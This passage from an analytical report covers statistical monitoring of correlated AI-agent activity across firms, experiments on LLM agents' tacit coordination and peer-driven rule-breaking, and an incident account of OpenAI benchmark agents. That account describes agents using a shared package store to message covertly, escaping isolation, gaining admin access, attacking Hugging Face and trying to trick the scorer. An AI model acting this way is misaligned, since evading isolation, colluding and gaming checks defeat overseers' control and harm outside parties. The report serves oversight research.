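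Each firm shares only one number, and detection depends on which number it is. If firms report only whether their alarm went off, about four of the 400 alarms go off by chance in a normal month, and 6.7 are expected when the pattern is present. A monitor that reacts to ten or more alarms has a false alarm rate just under 1% but detects the pattern only about 14% of the time. Most of the evidence is in small increases that no single firm would report. Trials with real bank records are a better guide to the practical gains from pooling than this model.

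### Shared ups and downs

Firms do not vary independently. Holidays, prices and the state of the economy affect many of them at once, and so might a shared AI model. Let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' ordinary activity, where 0 means that they have no linear relationship and 1 means that they move together exactly. If each firm's number has a variance of 1, the sum over *n* firms contains *n* variances of 1 and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

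[*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*.

The square root of this is the average's SD. A pattern that raises every firm's number by μ therefore produces a standardized shift of

μ/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Adding firms shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/*n* but leaves ρ unchanged. With μ = 0.2 and 400 firms, raising ρ from 0 to 0.05 reduces the standardized shift from 4 to 0.87 and the detection rate from about 95% to about 7%. In this model, a correlation of 0.05 means that common causes account for a twentieth of the variance in each firm's activity.

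| Firms in the pool | Detection rate, ρ = 0 | Detection rate, ρ = 0.01 | Detection rate, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 9.2% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 18% | 6.6% |
| 400 | 95% | 30% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 7.6% |

*Illustrative rates for a shift of 0.2 SD at every firm and a 1% false alarm rate.*

A pool of *n* correlated firms is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 400 firms are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and no pool can be equivalent to more than 20. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low".

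Neuroscientists face the same problem in measuring how well a group of brain cells can detect a faint stimulus. Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, explain that pooling more cells averages out their independent noise, but the noise they share comes to limit performance. The signal-to-noise formula in *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* is algebraically the same as the standardized shift above.

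This is somewhat less worrying for additive harms, because if shared variation is large enough to hide a pattern of extra orders, the market already has to cope with swings of about the same size. With ρ = 0.05, the SD of total monthly orders from the 3,000 component buyers is about 67,000 units. Ordinary demand would therefore use up the spare 60,000 in nearly one month in five, and suppliers would have good reason to keep more stock. But ordinary swings go both ways, while a lasting pattern would draw down stock every month. This reasoning also doesn't apply to code faults or cascades, where a tiny amount of activity can do the damage.

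### How alike AI models are

Forecasting experiments give some idea of how similarly AI models err, although a wrong forecast is different from an unusual order. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared agents' errors on 50 questions. The correlation between errors was about 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for those on different models. Ten agents on one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The market's margin of error was 5.2 percentage points, so the experiment shows no benefit from adding agents but does not establish that the market was worse.

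Using different developers' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation probably comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any special flaw. The paper also found signs that the models had seen some of the answers in training.

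*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a large literature assumes using different models is better than using one. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents in financial markets, cites a measurement of more than 350 models in which two models that both answered incorrectly gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The 2026 paper also argues that shared errors do not average out as the number of agents grows, and that they can build up when agents react to conditions they all helped create, such as a market price.

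If the ordinary activity of 400 firms had a correlation of 0.4, averaging would detect the 0.2 SD pattern only 2.2% of the time. The true correlation is probably much lower for purchasing, because a firm's orders depend on its own stock and customers as well as on its agent's judgement. Firms could measure it by comparing their activity over a period when they had no reason to suspect a problem.

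### Removing what firms have in common

A monitor can recover some of the lost statistical power if it has another way to measure the common causes. Suppose records of prices, holidays and past demand let it predict 90% of the shared variance. Subtracting that prediction from the average of 400 firms raises the detection rate from about 7% to about 50%.

A comparison group would work better. If the monitor also has records from 400 similar firms that do not use the suspect model but respond to the economy in the same way, it can subtract one group's average from the other's to cancel the common causes. With ρ = 0.05, it then detects the pattern about 72% of the time. The comparison fails if the pattern has also reached the other group, or if the model's users differ in another way, such as growing faster.

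Subtracting the affected firms' average does not help when every firm has the same shift, because it removes the pattern too. One month's numbers cannot show whether all 400 firms rose because of a harmful pattern or because business was good. The monitor needs outside information, a comparison group or a longer record to distinguish the two.

### When only a few firms are affected

The pattern might reach only 20 of the 400 firms. If those 20 shift by 0.2 SD and the firms are otherwise independent, the overall average rises by only 0.01 SD. That is 0.2 of the average's own SD, so pooling all 400 firms detects the pattern 1.7% of the time, the same rate as monitoring one affected firm. Pooling only the 20 affected firms would raise the rate to 7.6%, but that requires knowing which firms they are.

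Statisticians have developed better methods for rare signals. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, begin with a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the share of significant results with the share expected by chance:

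√*n* × (share significant at 5% − 0.05)/√(0.05 × 0.95).

He suggested treating a value of 2 or more as a sign that the tests as a whole contained a real effect. Donoho and Jin extended this into a method called higher criticism, which makes the same comparison at many significance levels, not only 5%, and uses the largest result. A monitor using it would count the firms that exceed each of many cut-offs and find the count that most exceeds what chance would produce.

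Higher criticism's advantage over averaging depends on the affected firms standing out more. Chance alone would put about 20 of the 400 firms above the 5% cut-off. If the 20 affected firms shift by 2 SDs, the count rises to about 32, an excess of 2.7 SDs. Above the 1% cut-off, it rises from 4 to about 11, an excess of 3.6 SDs, so even a simple count of alarms at that level does better than averaging. Higher criticism searches for the most informative cut-off, so the monitor does not have to choose it in advance.

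| Pattern among 400 independent firms | Detection by averaging | Detection by counting alarms at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 shift by 0.2 SD | 95% | 14% |
| 20 shift by 2 SDs | 37% | 72% |
| 20 shift by 0.2 SD | 1.7% | about 1% |

*Illustrative rates. The averaging test has a 1% false alarm rate, and the counting test reacts to ten or more alarms, which gives a rate just under 1%.*

In the last row, the monitor has only one month's numbers and does not know which 20 firms are affected. Under these conditions, no test with a 1% false alarm rate can detect the pattern more than about 3% of the time. This limit follows from the variance of the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the data are with the pattern than without it). For a test to do better, the affected firms would have to shift further or the pattern would have to last longer.

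Donoho and Jin worked out where such limits lie in very large samples. They write the affected share as *n*^(−β) and the shift as √(2*r* log *n*), so a larger β means a rarer signal and a larger *r* a stronger one. Detection becomes reliable as *n* grows if *r* exceeds a boundary:

- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1.

All methods fail below the boundary, but higher criticism succeeds above it, even when the analyst doesn't know how rare or strong the signal is. Tests that use only the most extreme result succeed over the same range for very rare signals, but they need a stronger signal when β is below ¾.

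Their simulation used a million observations, of which 1,000 were shifted by about 2.04 SDs. For signals this weak, their theory places the best evidence at about twice that shift. Above a cut-off of 4.08 SDs, we would expect about 22 unaffected observations by chance and about 21 affected ones. The affected observations almost double the count, raising it by more than four times the SD of the count expected by chance. A cut-off of 2.04 SDs would include far more affected observations, but also more than 20,000 unaffected ones.

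A monitor in this position could be confident that a pattern existed but still not know which firms to contact, because about half of the firms above the best cut-off would be unaffected. Donoho and Jin's theory includes a range of signals that are detectable but too faint to locate. Attribution (tracing an action to the agent that took it and to whoever is answerable for it) would then need other evidence.

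The theory also describes very large samples better than small ones. For one weak signal on the detectable side of the boundary, Donoho and Jin calculated an expected excess of 2.29 with ten billion observations, still below the approximate alarm level of 2.50. They left open whether their results were useful in small samples, and a pool of 400 firms is small by their standards. The later review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) covers extensions to signals that change the spread of the data as well as the average, and to normal backgrounds with an unknown but symmetric shape. Real purchasing data may not be symmetric, since a few very large orders could dominate.

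Noise shared across firms interferes less with detection when only a few firms carry the signal. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, found that the standard higher criticism method performs poorly with correlated noise, but that a modified version can use the correlation to improve detection. For example, if the noise is identical at every firm, the analyst can subtract it. When 20 of 400 firms shift by 2 SDs, subtracting the average lowers their signal by only 0.1 SD, because most firms are unaffected. Hall and Jin mostly assume that the analyst knows how the noise is correlated. A monitor would have to estimate this from past records, and firms that often changed their agents might leave it little stable history.

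### False alarms among thousands of patterns

The calculations so far assume that the monitor knows what to measure. In practice it would have to watch many components, suppliers, software libraries and types of message. If it tests 5,000 patterns a month at a 1% false alarm rate, it will raise about 50 false alarms a month. If five of the patterns are harmful and the monitor detects each with a probability of 95%, fewer than one alarm in ten will be genuine. If each alarm takes two working days to investigate, the false alarms alone will occupy about five full-time staff.

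The monitor can use a stricter cut-off. The Bonferroni method divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm among the 5,000 tests at or below 1%. A result must then reach 4.61 SDs, instead of 2.33, to trigger an alarm. For the pattern that shifts all 400 independent firms by 0.2 SD, the detection rate falls from 95% to about 27%. A pool of about 980 independent firms would restore it to 95%. If the firms had a correlation of 0.05, no number of firms would bring it back to 95%.

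A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the results and sets the cut-off according to how many patterns look unusual. With the expected share limited to 10%, the monitor would typically find about half of the five harmful patterns and would seldom investigate a false one. This suits a monitor with a small staff if it can tolerate missing the other half for a month.

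Higher criticism can also be applied across the 5,000 patterns, but only to detect that some alarms are probably real, not to identify them. If 80 alarms go off when chance would produce 50, the excess is more than four SDs, but the monitor still does not know which 30 or so to take seriously. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If they use the same firms' records, one public holiday could set off hundreds of alarms together, and the monitor might have several quiet months followed by one with more alarms than it could handle.

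For code changes the numbers are much larger. A 1% false alarm rate across 50 million pairs would produce 500,000 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%, the Bonferroni method would require evidence of more than six standard deviations for each pair, which two individual changes could hardly provide. Running the two changes together is more practical when a test can reproduce the fault.

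A stricter cut-off does not remove real but harmless patterns. Retailers' agents may all order more packaging before Christmas, and many firms may install the same security update the day it appears. The monitor could learn to expect these events from earlier years, but a harmful pattern that occurred at the same time would then be harder to detect. For an unfamiliar pattern, someone would still have to ask the firms why their agents had acted.

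## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Experiments are needed to learn how agents behave in groups, because calculations can only estimate what their actions might add up to. Researchers have tested parts of the takeover argument separately, usually with copies of one model playing a simple game. Most of these games give the agents a goal, so the results are better evidence of whether agents can act together than of whether they would choose to.

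### Matching choices without communication

If two agents each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, they will match once in a hundred tries on average. People do much better, because many choose 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such answers focal points, meaning options that stand out to everyone for reasons other than their payoff. Agents at different firms might use focal points to settle on the same day or supplier without contacting one another.

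Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to pick any answer, guess what another player would pick, or try to match the other player. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The models all saw the same questions and answer options but had no contact with each other.

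The researchers scored the answers with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players choose option *j*, the index is

Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1)/[*n*(*n* − 1)].

If seven of ten players choose one option and three choose another, the index is 48/90, or 0.53. Multiplying the index by the number of options makes it comparable across questions with different numbers of options. With four options the result is 2.1, while random choice would average 1.

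The main comparison used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When told only to pick an answer, the models matched more often than people did, but their lead narrowed when players were trying to match. They stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose central options and missed cultural cues. A prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list.

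Models from the same family matched substantially more often because their answers varied less. This supports the concern about firms relying on a few models, but a high score when models are simply asked to pick an answer shows only that they answer alike. Improvement when players are told to try to match is better evidence of coordination, and people improved more than the models did.

Aharon and colleagues also tried a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. For each disk on a board, two players each choose which of them should get it. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Paired with recorded choices from students, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a strategy of always giving the disk to the nearer player. So a conflict of interest, like the one between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, does not necessarily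 prevent tacit coordination. But both games offer few options, and a purchasing agent may have thousands.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

An agent considering a risky plan might treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies will do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this reasoning with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and collected ten decisions at each level. Both players knew the rules and the similarity score, but they could not talk to each other.

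When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected throughout.

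In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability *p* that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If a model assumes that the other player will copy its choice with probability *p* and otherwise defect, cooperating pays 3*p* on average and defecting pays 1, so it should cooperate when *p* is above one third. If it assumes that the other player will otherwise do the opposite of what it does, it should cooperate only when 3*p* > *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 71%. Neither calculation requires any concern for the other player. All the models gave self-interest as an important reason in their explanations, and they rarely expressed concern for joint welfare.

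Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, which suggests that false scores would work too. Firms' agents would not normally receive a score, but when models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's answers and reasoning, they consistently rated the other model as very similar to themselves. Firms' agents might therefore cooperate with unfamiliar ones that only seemed to be copies of them, which would help both real conspirators and investigators posing as copies.

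Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players. In the mathematical model that Kundu and colleagues propose, each other player copies an agent's change of strategy with probability *b*. In equilibrium, a player's payoff can fall short of the best result available when everyone plays the same strategy by at most

*R*(1 − *b*^(*n*−1)),

where *R* is the gap between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs and *n* is the number of players. With *b* = 0.95, the limit is 5% of *R* for two players but more than 99% for a hundred. The actual shortfall may be smaller, but the model guarantees almost nothing for groups that large unless the agents are nearly identical.

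### Taking different roles

Some combined effects would need agents to act differently from one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a game in which ten agents each propose a whole number and the total must equal a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not know one another's guesses or how many agents are playing. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so if the target is 303, agents that always guess alike can alternate between totals of 300 and 310 but never reach it.

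Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. Agents in the first condition received only the rules, those in the second also received personas, and those in the third received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Agents with personas differed more consistently in their guesses, and those with the extra instruction differed most. But the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target.

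To look for coordination that success rates might miss, Riedl tested whether the group's error predicted its next error better than the agents' separate guesses did:

*I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. A positive value indicates a pattern in the group that the individual guesses do not explain. About 3.5% of groups showed a significant result when tested individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence for group-level patterns depends on tests that combine many groups.

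Groups succeeded more often when their members both followed the common signal and contributed different information, though neither alone predicted success. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this result as evidence that coordination needs a balance of the two. In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were a little over a third of those for a group of three.

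Riedl's agents could adjust to one another only because they all received the same feedback. Agents at different firms could get shared feedback from a market price or a supplier's published stock level. Riedl's agents also started with a common target, which agents at different firms would have to acquire in some other way.

### How a convention spreads

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave agents slightly more information. In each interaction, two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. Agents then saw their partner's choice and remembered their last five interactions, but nobody told them that they belonged to a group. All agents in a group ran on the same model, which was either one of three Llama models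 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are now old.

In 20 to 40 runs per model, whole groups settled on a single letter, by about round 15 for all models except Llama 2. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The groups favoured certain letters even when individual agents did not. When Llama 3.1 agents had to choose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and an estimated 56.3% by their third, and the groups went on to favour M. A firm that tested one such agent before it had interacted with any others would have found no preference.

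The researchers then added agents that always named the other letter. The share of these agents needed to switch the whole group to that letter ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. In some groups, an outsider who controlled one agent could therefore have changed what all the others did, as one early rioter can start a cascade in Granovetter's model.

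Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have learned about such games in training and known that a player should repeat a successful choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that repeating a successful letter would keep different pairs on different letters instead of uniting the group. When they asked models directly, every response described a game against one opponent. They also argued that a group following a remembered script would not have given way to a committed minority. This defends the group-level result well, but training may still have taught the models useful habits for playing in pairs, and a firm's agent would have had the same training.

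### When each agent sees only part of the task

An agent might contribute to a harmful plan because it sees only its own part. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. They used five models and twelve scenarios, with 15 runs of each consulting scenario and 50 of each software scenario.

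In the ten consulting scenarios, a client asked for a business proposal, such as a plan to increase a regional bank's profits from loans. The researchers based each request on conduct that a US federal agency had alleged was unlawful. The teams had managers, specialists such as cost analysts, and interns who searched the web. Team members communicated by email, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and simulated the team's discussion before writing. Another AI model graded the proposals for business value and ethics, using an ethics standard adapted from the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

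In the two software scenarios, agents acting as project managers and programmers shared a codebase and assigned work through tickets. One team built a program to recommend 50 news articles with as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more readers. The other built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics scores depended on how much misinformation the first program recommended and how many sepsis cases the second missed.

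On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. In the consulting scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. They refused more requests, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that did what the client asked. Human raters judged 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written each one, and gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

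The transcripts suggest why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that made financial projections or searched the web did their part without considering them. Agents working alone were given the whole problem and always discussed ethics. Some team members ignored emails about ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but it approved the strategy without objecting.

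These transcripts do not prove that dividing the task caused the difference, because the teams also had extra agents and a different way of working. A better test would give some team members the full brief and others only their own part, and keep everything else the same. Across 90 randomly assembled teams with varied structures, sizes and lines of communication, the gap did not depend strongly on any of these factors.

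The newer Claude Opus 4.5 nearly eliminated the gap in two of the three settings.

| Setting | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

*Team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the regression by Shen and colleagues.*

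In the news task, single agents and teams were both more cautious with Opus 4.5, by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini teams often failed to format their emails correctly. Splitting a task among agents can therefore weaken a model's ethical restraint, but the effect varies with the model and the task.

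Each of these teams belonged to one organization, and a manager could review its final proposal or program. If an outside operator divided a plan among many firms, no manager could review the whole plan. The firms' agents might also know even less than the interns in these teams, who at least knew they were working with others for a client.

### Self-interest in shared markets and resources

Agents can damage a market without planning to if each does what is most profitable for its own firm. In 2024, Fish and colleagues had language-model agents set prices for competing sellers, and the prices settled above the competitive level although nobody had told the agents to collude. In the GovSim simulations of the same year, agents harvested a shared resource such as a fish stock, and most of the models tested exhausted it. Those models are now several generations old. Field data on automated pricing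 is available from retail petrol, and some more recent laboratory experiments test newer models in simpler games.

In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Suppose four agents have 10 tokens each and the pot doubles. If all contribute everything, each ends with 20. If one keeps its tokens while the other three contribute everything, it ends with 25 and they end with 15 each. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models from several families on a game like this, in which agents could also pay to enforce cooperation. Models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, so more capable models will not necessarily take better care of a shared resource.

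Models from different developers also behave very differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models from seven providers played 38 games in 51,906 trials. All agents could see the rules and a full record of earlier rounds. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, in some cases even after the other player had defected. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.8% of the time, typically for nine rounds before defecting in the last, when the other player could no longer retaliate.

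The length of an agent's memory can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, without writing out its reasoning, cooperated in about 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see one earlier round but in only 25% when it could see 80. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated, however much history they saw. A firm could therefore change how its agent treats other firms' agents by giving it a longer memory, without changing the agent's model or permissions.

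Cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Sellers that cooperate can keep prices high at their customers' expense, and a takeover would require agents to cooperate against people. A model that defects readily might exhaust a fishery, but it would also be unreliable in a conspiracy. A single cooperation score therefore cannot measure the overall danger. Players in these games also receive information about how their choices affect the group, whereas a purchasing agent may lack the information that a component is about to run out.

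### Following peers past a rule

An agent in the Hugging Face breach cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) describes a controlled test of this influence at Check Point, which sells security software for AI agents. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. To obey the rule, it had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. It could read updates from ten teammates on a message board, but Check Point had scripted all the updates, so the experiment had only one live agent. The article does not name the agent's model, which it describes as a leading frontier model.

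Check Point ran each condition hundreds of times. It had adjusted the task so that the agent would break the rule in about half of the runs, but the starting rate varied between series. In one series, the agent opened the folder in 33% of runs without pressure. Direct persuasion lowered the rate to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour.

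Teammates who changed their own behaviour had the opposite effect. They first agreed to obey the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder, without asking the agent to do the same. In the main series, violations rose from 44% with no reversals to 74% with four and 98% with eight. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal may look like new information, while an argument is easier to recognise as pressure.

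If all the teammates had been live agents that reacted in the same way, some breaking the rule might have led others to break it too. On average, more than four of ten agents would break the rule without any example. Interpolation between the test's figures suggests that four or five reversals would raise the rate to about 76%, and seven or eight would raise it to about 96%. But this estimate depends on a task designed to tempt the agent. In a group where hardly any agents broke the rule at first, there might be no reversals for the others to follow.

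In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. An investigator with only that agent's log would miss the teammates' influence, which appeared only when Check Point compared runs with different numbers of reversals. Laurmaa recommends recording every message an agent receives before it acts. When agents deal with other firms, some of those messages may be in the other firms' records.

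The software in this test did not block the forbidden action, so an enforced access rule would have stopped every violation. Such a rule cannot stop an agent from copying others in ways its permissions allow. The experiment with letters suggests that agents follow one another when no rule is involved, but Check Point did not test that.

### Agents at separate firms

None of these experiments measured the combined effects of agents that worked at separately run firms and stayed within real permissions. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested groups of up to 200 agents, but the agents only named letters. Shen and colleagues gave agents realistic work, but the agents were all inside one organization and had a common goal. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report on agents that cross organizational boundaries proposes controls that depend on methods and infrastructure that still have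 gaps. It lists the evaluation of multi-agent systems as one of those gaps.

Researchers could begin with a simulated market of a hundred firms that buy the same scarce component. Each firm would have its own agent, instructions and records, and its purchasing software would enforce an order limit. They could run every agent on one model, then on several, with and without messages between firms, and record how often the component ran out. To help show whether the agents had been coordinating, they could remove half of them and keep the price and news that the rest saw the same.

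## Incidents and field data from working AI agents

Experiments don't show what firms let their agents do in practice, or how agents behave outside situations designed to study their cooperation. Developers' usage data provides a little evidence about what firms allow. Most of the detailed evidence about how agents behave outside experiments comes from incidents in which they did things they weren't allowed to do.

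### What firms let agents do

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic classified a sample of the actions that customers' agents took through its public API. Nearly half involved software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% from agents that appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

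These figures count actions, so they cannot show how many firms let agents pay suppliers or place orders, or with what spending limits. A single firm with a busy coding agent can produce more actions than a hundred firms whose agents each pay a few invoices. A small percentage of irreversible actions can also be a large number. If agents took 100 million actions, 0.8% would be 800,000.

### How isolated agents found one another

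In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate computing environment meant to keep it isolated. But they could all install software from the same internal package store.

The agents had begun communicating through this store two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and started adding their own. They exchanged these messages using the shared credentials OpenAI had given them to install packages, without exploiting any flaw.

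This part of the incident comes closest to authorized action. The store accepted every note under credentials that OpenAI had issued for installing software, but OpenAI had not intended the agents to talk to each other. Other firms could make the same mistake, because almost any shared system that stores text can carry messages, including a supplier's order form with a comments field.

By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board, and in late June others gained administrator access. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after heavy use crashed it. It then removed the shared credentials from new work and blocked the flaws it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents found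 another way to leave notes.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 50 agents joined the main new board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

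Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. Those that did had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI says that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

### Why the agents worked together

Agents given impossible tasks all aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Nobody had told them to pursue this together. They shared the aim because they faced the same obstacle, so a shared aim can arise from agents' circumstances without a hidden aim from training. But this aim was narrow, and agents at different firms would share it only if they faced a similar obstacle.

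Training did contribute to how they pursued it. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this taught some of them to look for other agents even without the tool. Training sometimes rewarded this improvised contact. In one of the training runs that produced the model that led the attack, unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A habit learned in training could reach every firm that uses the model. OpenAI had not planned to release the model that led the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, played a smaller part.

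The agents divided the work among themselves. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originally came from it. The agents also developed shared terms for claiming a job or telling others to stop. They still sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to deceive the scorer.

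Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes observers who were struck by agents sacrificing themselves for the group. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little of their working budget left, and some of the agents they approached already believed that the scorer would disqualify them. These agents gave up little by helping, which makes their sacrifice less surprising. But they could also have done nothing, and a conspiracy would benefit from members willing to help when they had nothing to gain.

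The attack on Hugging Face began as research for the group by agents who hoped that records of other ExploitGym tests there would reveal how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. This is consistent with Check Point's experiment on peer influence, although nobody has rerun the incident without the messages to measure their effect.

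Hundreds of agents helped attack another company to get around a check that did not exist. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer that the scorer wanted for any task. But they concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The agent that started the board passed this belief on to the newcomer that became its main coordinator. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the answers would probably have passed. The agents could have corrected their mistake with one simple test.

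### How close this came to a takeover

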